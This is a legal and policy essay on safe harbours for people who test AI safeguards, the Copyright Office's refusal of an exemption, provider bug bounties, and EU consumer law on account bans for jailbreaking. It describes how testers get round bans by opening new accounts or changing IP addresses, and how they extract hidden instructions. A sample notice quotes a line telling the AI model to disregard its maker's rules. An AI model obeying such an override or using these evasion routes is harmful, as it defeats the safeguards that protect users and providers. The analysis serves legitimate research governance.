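Longpre and colleagues propose two safe harbours, which are promises not to punish or sue people who test safeguards in good faith under stated conditions.

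Under the legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue, treats the research as authorised under computer fraud law, gives up any section 1201 claim and waives the terms that would forbid the test. Under the technical safe harbour, it promises reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts, a transparent appeal if it does, and reinstatement if the research was in good faith.

In return, testers must limit themselves to the systems the company has listed. They must report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. If they come across someone else's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

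Both promises would cover testing for anything a usage policy forbids, including hateful or dangerous text. In early 2024, most safe harbours covered only traditional security flaws, such as a way into another person's account. Anthropic and Meta also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important thing to change, and they are right, because a company that dislikes a finding could otherwise withdraw its protection after reading it.

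A provider can't promise testers immunity from prosecution. In some places, generating sexual images of children is a crime even when done to test a filter, so a tester there needs legal authorization as well as the provider's permission.

### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201, the anti-circumvention law that Microsoft relied on against the Azure group. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one to cover research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, supported the request, and so did several academics who co-wrote the safe-harbour paper. They wanted the exemption to cover research into other harmful outputs too.

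In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, recommended refusing. She agreed that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright. Her objection was that section 1201 didn't seem to forbid it in the first place. She went through three obstacles that researchers had described:

| Obstacle | How researchers get past it | Why the Register doubted that section 1201 applies |
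|---|---|---|
| Account requirements | They open a new account after a ban | The new login is valid, and most trial courts don't treat using a valid login as circumvention |
| Limits on the number of requests | They wait between requests or change internet address | Waiting complies with the limit, and the limit doesn't require a key or anything similar |
| Filters and trained refusals | They write jailbreak instructions | Countless ordinary prompts get through, and the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt |

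She concluded that account terms and companies' enforcement of them were what restricted the research. The best evidence was a study of jailbreaks on several chatbots. Its researchers ran only a small experiment on Baidu's Ernie because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts, and they didn't say that copyright law had deterred them. Southen finished his project by opening two more accounts, and Midjourney is not known to have threatened him with a section 1201 claim.

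The Register quoted Longpre and colleagues' statement that legal protection doesn't prevent suspensions. They wrote it to argue for a technical safe harbour, but it also supports her view that an exemption wouldn't have solved their main problem.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Register on exemptions, agreed with her about accounts and request limits. But it thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions could be circumvention if the model had been trained not to reveal them. It also argued that account terms and copyright law can both deter people, and that breaking the terms may have milder consequences than violating section 1201.

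NTIA's example is stronger than an ordinary jailbreak because the hidden instructions already exist and may be copyrighted. But the Register is more convincing on the exemption as a whole, since nobody identified a project that a researcher had abandoned because of section 1201. She also warned that an exemption might imply that any testing outside it was illegal.

The refusal therefore helps testers whom a provider sues under section 1201, because they can cite the Register's analysis, though courts don't have to follow it. Her analysis doesn't help against a claim for breach of contract, and she said explicitly that she wasn't approving of people who open new accounts after a ban.

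Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said the decision was not a judgement on the proposed research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). In the Federal Register (2024), the Librarian accepted the recommendation, called section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies", and urged Congress to consider the issue. The current exemptions last until October 2027, and supporters can try again in the next round if they bring better evidence.

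### What companies have adopted since

OpenAI acted first, extending its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the safe-harbour paper. By July 2024, it promised safe harbour in its bounty rules for research on "model issues", including jailbreaks, although it wouldn't normally pay for them. But its current usage policy bans "unsolicited safety testing", so testers would be safer asking OpenAI whether the 2024 promise still applies before relying on it.

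Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that no major developer of AI models offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

In another 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group called for standard forms for reporting flaws, wider disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a way to send one report to every company a flaw affects. The last proposal matters most for applications, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and a tester can't know every product that runs on those models.

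In January, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research, which it says reflects recommendations including those in the 2025 paper. Companies that run programmes on HackerOne's platform can choose to adopt it. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* rules, a company can't decide on its own that a tester acted in bad faith, and can't withdraw protection retroactively. These terms address the complaint about sole discretion. But adopting them doesn't expand the list of systems that testers may attack, so a company can display the safe harbour badge and still leave its main chatbot off the list.

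Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but hadn't yet done the same for AI safety researchers. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer fraud law. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the new safe harbour was meant to build on that policy. The department's policy doesn't clearly cover AI safety research, because a chatbot that gives cruel advice may not have a "security flaw". It also doesn't stop companies from suing researchers.

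### Three programmes in 2026

Providers pay some people to attack their models. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of questions. OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme for safety problems in March. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned an earlier biology challenge into a permanent private programme.

| | Anthropic's programme | OpenAI's public programme | OpenAI's biology programme |
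|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | People Anthropic accepts and invites | Researchers who apply | People OpenAI selects |
| What they may test | Safeguards against biological threats, on a free test version of the model | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's information, ways around account bans; not jailbreaks in general | Safeguards against biological threats |
| What to report | Universal jailbreaks that produce detailed harmful answers | Problems with plausible, material harm; a hijack has to work at least half the time | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set challenge |
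| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | No rule in the announcement | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Top reward | $35,000 | Not announced | $50,000 |

These programmes let people do dangerous research more safely. A tester who finds a way to extract instructions for a biological weapon shouldn't post it online, and it is reasonable to require secrecy in return for permission to test.

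These programmes are a poor substitute for independent research on other subjects. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a model encourages eating disorders when it plays a sympathetic friend. Neither biology programme covers this. OpenAI's public programme might, because it considers other flaws case by case if they directly harm users and OpenAI can take a specific step to fix them. But a tendency to flatter vulnerable people may have no single fix, and the psychologist would have to ask OpenAI before starting.

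The confidentiality rules also let the provider control what the public learns. Anthropic may publish or share participants' data indefinitely, but participants need its consent to describe even a jailbreak it has repaired. A fairer rule would let participants publish the general finding after the repair, without the text of the jailbreak. OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules came closer, because OpenAI aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report.

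People outside these programmes can sometimes still report what they find. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says the company also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks on the most dangerous subjects. OpenAI directs jailbreak reports to channels separate from its process for technical vulnerabilities. But the existence of a reporting channel doesn't mean that people are allowed to look for jailbreaks.

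### Testing through someone else's application

Suppose the psychologist wants to test the storytelling application instead, because its characters may behave worse than the model does alone. The application uses Claude through OpenRouter, so three companies' rules apply to the test.

The psychologist needs the developer's permission to test its filter and use its servers. Anthropic and OpenRouter each also require prior approval, and OpenRouter forbids the developer to "permit" jailbreaking without its approval. Giving the psychologist permission before getting the required approval could therefore itself breach the developer's contract.

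| Who has agreed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Only Anthropic | The developer can close the psychologist's account or claim a breach of its own terms |
| Only the developer | Anthropic or OpenRouter can suspend the developer |
| Anthropic and the developer | OpenRouter can still suspend the developer |
| All three | The test can still break the law or harm other people |

Anthropic's permission to run a test doesn't ordinarily bind the developer whose application is being tested, because Anthropic can waive only its own right to object. Equally, the developer can't authorise a test on Anthropic's behalf.

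The developer can choose to accept the provider's permission. The model clause suggested earlier does this by allowing a bypass if "the company responsible for the safeguard" has agreed in writing. Under that clause, a letter from Anthropic could permit a tester to bypass Claude's refusals but not the developer's word filter. The developer could still enforce its other terms, such as a ban on automated accounts.

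A provider could go further and require every developer to admit testers the provider has approved. That would make it easier to study applications whose developers would rather not know about flaws in them. However, a small developer might have to pay for thousands of test messages. A provider that wants such a rule should cover those costs and keep testers away from real users' stories.

Current testing programmes don't give researchers permission to test a model through another company's application. Anthropic gives participants its own test version of the model, so acceptance into its programme doesn't authorise an attack on, for example, a storytelling application. For tests that connect its agents to outside tools, OpenAI explicitly requires participants to follow the terms of any third party involved. HackerOne told the U.S. Copyright Office about a similar gap, in which a model's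 owner might join a research programme while the platforms that run the model don't. The Register of Copyrights found no evidence on the point and didn't resolve it.

The psychologist also has to keep the test from hurting the developer, because Anthropic could suspend everyone over a burst of forbidden requests. The developer should run the test under a separate access key, tell both suppliers the dates and attach an identifier used only for the tester. The separate identifier would matter even more on an OpenAI model, since OpenAI can't yet undo a block.

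Testers who are studying the model itself can often test it directly, which is simpler because they need only the provider's permission. They need to test the application only if they are studying what its developer added, such as filters, hidden instructions and characters. Of these, hidden instructions carry the greatest legal risk, because NTIA thought that extracting them could violate section 1201. The developer's permission should therefore mention them specifically.

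If the test reveals a flaw in Claude, the developer will want to tell Anthropic, which could then take action against the psychologist if Anthropic hadn't agreed to the test. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has two good rules for this in its bounty programme. Before it passes a report to another affected company, it gets that company to commit not to take legal action against the researcher. It also shares the researcher's name only with written permission. An application's developer could copy both rules with almost no effort or expense.

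### People who only claim to be testing

The main objection to broad exceptions is that abusers would use them too. Anyone caught with a jailbreak can say it was research, and a provider can't know what they intended. The Register of Copyrights said she would have serious reservations about an exemption for using other companies' servers without permission. She cited the risk of abuse and the cost of running large numbers of requests, which could make it harder to offer free or cheap services.

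Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on what people do, which someone can check afterwards. A man who makes sexual images of his neighbour, keeps them and reports nothing can't meet the conditions, whatever he calls himself. The provider can still sue him. If the safe harbour is purely legal, the provider can also block his requests and close his account, so he gains very little by lying.

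This reply is less convincing for the technical safe harbour, because closing an account also stops further attempts. Suppose each attempt to extract a dangerous recipe has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. If the provider closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 18%. If a false claim of research keeps the account open for 500 attempts, that chance rises above 99%. A review a month later might expose the false claim, but a person who had obtained the recipe would still have it.

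For this reason, the paper suggests registering researchers in advance. Universities, nonprofits or a public body would vouch for them, give them access keys and be responsible for any misuse of the keys. Meta has shared social media data with researchers through the University of Michigan in a similar way. Registration makes it harder to falsely claim to be testing in good faith, but it favours people with institutional backing over those without it, such as Southen, an artist. A company that chose its own partners could also leave out its critics.

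The alternative is for the provider to let anyone test but suspend accounts as usual, then quickly reinstate honest researchers after an independent appeal. An abuser gains no extra attempts unless the appeal succeeds. An honest tester loses some time, which is tolerable if a review takes three days but could ruin a project if it takes three months.

Providers could vary their rules by subject, requiring registration and a separate test version for biological weapons and other subjects where one successful jailbreak could be disastrous. For bias, bad advice or rude characters, someone who is wrongly protected can do much less damage, so a published safe harbour with review afterwards should be enough. Providers currently pay most for jailbreaks on the high-risk subjects, while people who study the lower-risk ones often have to test without permission or not at all.

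## European consumers: unfair terms, reasons and appeals

Most people who lose an account over a suspected jailbreak aren't researchers, so even a generous safe harbour for researchers wouldn't help them. In the EU, though, an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer, even one who clicked to accept it.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines six chatbots' terms from an EU consumer's point of view. The chatbots are Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT and Le Chat, which is made by the French company Mistral. The paper covers 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025.

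They compared the terms using a codebook of 59 questions, most with set answers. The questions include whether the terms promise any level of quality, who is liable when an output breaks the rules, and whether a user can request human review. Four annotators worked in pairs, with a different pair for each chatbot. In 57 cases one annotator recorded something the other hadn't, and in 29 they recorded different things. An annotator with experience of legal terms then settled the answer with them. An ordinary user will probably miss more than researchers working from a checklist.

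All six services make users solely responsible for what they type and for the model's answers. All six can suspend or close an account over a violation, but none explains which violations lead to which penalty. All but Google expressly ban jailbreaking and say they provide the service "as is", and none promises any particular accuracy or reliability.

Pandit and colleagues argue that users can't meet this responsibility because they can't control the filters, the hidden instructions or the model. Users can only respond to a bad answer by rewording their prompts, which can itself look like jailbreaking.

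The argument is weaker for people who knowingly write a jailbreak, because they control whether they do so. Klyman similarly thinks it may be workable to hold people responsible for maliciously generating self-harm content to spread online, but not for turning to a model for help when they are vulnerable.

The study covers only the written terms, and a company may treat its users better than its terms require. Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI have since updated some of their documents. The researchers call most of the terms they criticise "potentially" unfair, which leaves the decision to regulators and courts.

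### When a term is unfair

Suppose Claire, an amateur writer in Lyon, pays €120 for a year of the storytelling application. After three months a filter flags her robot character, who "disobeys its makers", and the developer closes her account. It relies on this clause:

> We may close your account at any time, at our sole discretion, if we suspect that you have tried to circumvent a safeguard.

The European Union's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC on unfair terms in consumer contracts* (1993) protects people acting outside their trade or profession. Claire qualifies because she writes for pleasure, but a professional novelist might not. The developer doesn't qualify when it buys access to Claude, so the directive doesn't limit the terms Anthropic can set for it.

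A court first asks whether the two sides negotiated the term individually. They didn't, because Claire couldn't change the developer's standard terms. The court then asks whether the term, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. It also considers the rest of the contract, so a good appeal procedure there would help the developer.

The directive includes a list of terms that may be unfair. Five entries matter here:

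| Terms that may be unfair | Claire's case |
|---|---|
| The company can end the contract at its discretion, but the consumer can't | Applies if Claire couldn't cancel during the year |
| The company ends the contract and keeps money for services it hasn't supplied | Applies if the terms let the developer keep the remaining €90 |
| The company can end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice or serious grounds | Doesn't apply to a one-year plan, but could apply to a monthly plan that runs until someone cancels |
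| Only the company may interpret a term | Arguably applies, because the developer alone decides what counts as circumvention |
| The consumer can't take legal action, or can't get the evidence for it | Would apply if another term made the developer's records final |

The clause is probably unfair, because it lets the developer close an account over a suspicion that has no reasonable basis. The developer can fairly say that it sometimes has to act before it is sure, but that justifies a short suspension better than a permanent closure. A fairer clause would let it suspend an account on reasonable grounds, and close it only after reading the text and considering the user's reply.

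Written terms must also be in plain, intelligible language, and if a term's meaning is in doubt, the reading most favourable to the consumer prevails. This would help Claire if the clause protected only "measures we put on our Services" and the safeguard was Anthropic's. The rule doesn't apply when a consumer organisation challenges a company's standard terms in general, presumably because the company could otherwise defend an unfair clause by suggesting a mild reading.

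If the clause is unfair, it doesn't bind Claire, but the rest of the contract normally continues. The developer may still be able to close her account under national contract law if she seriously broke the rules. The developer would generally have to prove the breach, and a flag on a line about a robot is very weak evidence.

A company can't avoid these rules by choosing the law of a non-EU country if the contract is closely connected with a member state. DeepSeek's terms said that only Chinese law applied, which Pandit and colleagues consider unfair.

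The directive also creates a problem for developers who make users follow "the current version" of a provider's policy. Its list includes terms that consumers had no real chance to read before agreeing to the contract, and terms that let a company change the contract without a valid reason stated in the contract. A company may reserve the right to change an open-ended contract if it gives reasonable notice and lets the consumer leave. So a developer that never told its users about Anthropic's November ban on cruelty to its models would struggle to enforce the ban against Claire.

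Few people will sue over €90, so the directive requires member states to let consumer organisations or others with a legitimate interest challenge unfair terms. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned. But countries may limit fines to terms that their law always treats as unfair, or that a company keeps using after a final ruling against them.

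### What a digital service has to deliver

*Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets common rules for digital services that don't match the contract. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the service must have the features and functions the contract describes. It must also be fit for the purposes people normally use such services for, according to the text in Better Regulation's *Article 8 Objective requirements for conformity* (2019), which mentions accessibility and continuity.

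An application advertised for writing crime fiction may fail this test if it refuses every murder scene. Refusing to provide a usable recipe for poison doesn't fail it, because novelists don't normally need one. A blanket "as is" disclaimer won't excuse the refusal of murder scenes, because a company can depart from the normal standard only if it tells the consumer about the particular shortcoming and the consumer separately accepts it.

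If the developer closed Claire's account by mistake, she isn't getting the service she paid for. She can ask the developer to restore the account. If it doesn't, she can generally end the contract and recover the €90. National law determines whether she can get compensation for other harm, according to ECC Finland's *Digital content and services*. It also determines when a company may end a contract because the consumer broke it.

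Claire has the same claim if Anthropic suspends the whole application over someone else's jailbreak, because her contract is with the developer. National law decides whether she can also claim against companies further up the chain. If the application has 50,000 subscribers in the EU who each pay €10 a month, half a month offline could cost the developer €250,000 in price reductions, which it probably couldn't recover from Anthropic.

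Many writers care more about their stories than about the money. legalblog.ie's *Digital Content [EU]* says that after a contract ends, companies must under certain conditions let consumers retrieve content they created, free of charge and within a reasonable time. The EU wrote this rule mainly for consumers who leave because a service is faulty, so a developer might argue that it doesn't cover someone it has banned. Under data protection law, people can also generally request a copy of their personal data. Five of the six services in the study explicitly treat prompts and answers as personal data.

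### Whether the Digital Services Act covers a chatbot

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries according to the type of service they provide. Every intermediary must explain in its terms how it restricts users' content, including any use of algorithms and human review, and must apply those rules proportionately. A hosting service, which stores information at users' request, must also give reasons when it removes their content or closes their accounts for breaking its rules. An online platform, which also makes that information public, must let users complain about such decisions free of charge for at least six months, and can't leave those complaints entirely to software.

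It isn't obvious which category of the Digital Services Act a chatbot belongs in. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT was a "Very Large Online Search Engine". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that can answer prompts in several ways, including by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet additional duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being.

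Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users, and that how the DSA applies to ordinary chat is still unsettled. The designation also may not entitle a suspected jailbreaker to reasons or a complaints process, because the duties to provide them apply to hosting services and online platforms, and the DSA doesn't say whether a search engine is either.

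Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that search engines are hosting services, and that ChatGPT is a hosting service in any case because it stores prompts at users' request. Hacker and colleagues had written in 2023 that users of such models can hardly be said to provide the information, since the model writes the text. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that users do provide their prompts and the instructions for custom GPTs.

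This reply is convincing for saved instructions, which people deliberately store for later. It is less convincing for a prompt typed once, because many people don't care whether the service keeps it. It fails if the service deletes everything immediately.

Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that public custom GPTs make ChatGPT an online platform, because any registered user can find them. This argument applies at least as well to characters that users publish in a storytelling application. Sharing by private link probably isn't enough, since the DSA requires the information to be available to a potentially unlimited number of people. OpenAI seems to accept part of this argument, because its report for 2025 says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under the DSA's complaint rule.

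| What the service does | Clear rules | Reasons | Complaint route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers prompts and stores nothing | Uncertain | Probably not | Probably not |
| Stores private chats or characters | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Publishes users' characters | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the company is small |
| Searches the web | Yes | Disputed | Probably not |

A chatbot inside a social network may be treated differently. Before the designation, a Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT were part of a social network, as Grok is.

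If Claire had published her robot, the developer would have to give her reasons. It might not have to offer her a way to complain, because the DSA exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover. The application's 50,000 subscribers each pay €120 a year, or €6 million in total, so the developer could easily qualify.

Users of larger platforms can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* reports that the Appeals Centre received 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, just over 12,000 of them within its scope. The Appeals Centre says the share of cases in which platforms send it the disputed content has stopped rising.

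An internal appeal is often worth trying first. Automattic approved 42% of users' appeals on its social network Tumblr in the second half of 2025, or 47% excluding duplicates. Those appeals concerned posts and blogs, so they don't show how often an AI company would reverse a jailbreak ban.

### Reasons that don't help evaders

Companies can reply that detailed reasons also help jailbreakers. Someone could open ten accounts, save a slightly different jailbreak on each, and learn from the closure notices which words to avoid.

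This is a good reason to keep a filter's workings secret, but not to tell users nothing. The DSA requires a company to state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and whether it used automation. The company doesn't have to publish its detection thresholds. A determined jailbreaker also learns something from every refusal, usually within seconds, so a notice that arrives days later adds little.

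A developer could give enough detail in a few sentences:

> We have suspended your account. On 3 November you saved a description of a character called Marrow. The last line tells the AI model to disregard its maker's rules, which section 6 of our terms forbids. Our software flagged the description and an employee read it. You can appeal free of charge until 3 May, and you can download your stories in the meantime.

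Marrow's author learns what the developer objects to, but not how the software found it. The developer couldn't honestly send Claire the same notice, because her line describes a robot in a story. An employee who had to write down the reasons would probably realize this before closing Claire's account.

Companies have a stronger case for secrecy when they link a new account to a banned one, because naming the shared device or payment card would show the user what to change. But an innocent user can't answer an accusation about an account they have never heard of. The company could show part of the other account's email address, which would often be enough for the user to explain that the account belongs to a relative.

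### How much companies disclose

Companies disclose more about enforcement than in Klyman's 2023 baseline, when 3 of 10 explained how they enforced their policies and 2 gave users any justification. Klyman reports that by May 2024, 10 of 14 developers disclosed at least some general details about enforcement, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal, and 7 disclosed whether they gave users a justification. However, the group of companies had changed, and a few general details were enough to count. A company could also disclose that it gives users no justification. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its generative AI policy.

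Pandit and colleagues provide more recent evidence on a slightly different question. In the terms they read in November 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered some human involvement in decisions to suspend or close an account, while DeepSeek and Mistral didn't mention any.

European law has since produced more data, but it doesn't reveal much about jailbreaks. In its report for 2025, OpenAI says it received no orders from EU authorities under the DSA to remove illegal content or provide information. Its moderation in the EU that year therefore resulted from users' reports or its own checks, which makes its internal standards especially important. The most useful figures would be how many accounts each company closed for suspected circumvention, how many of those users appealed and how many got their accounts back. A company could publish all three without revealing anything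 about its filters.
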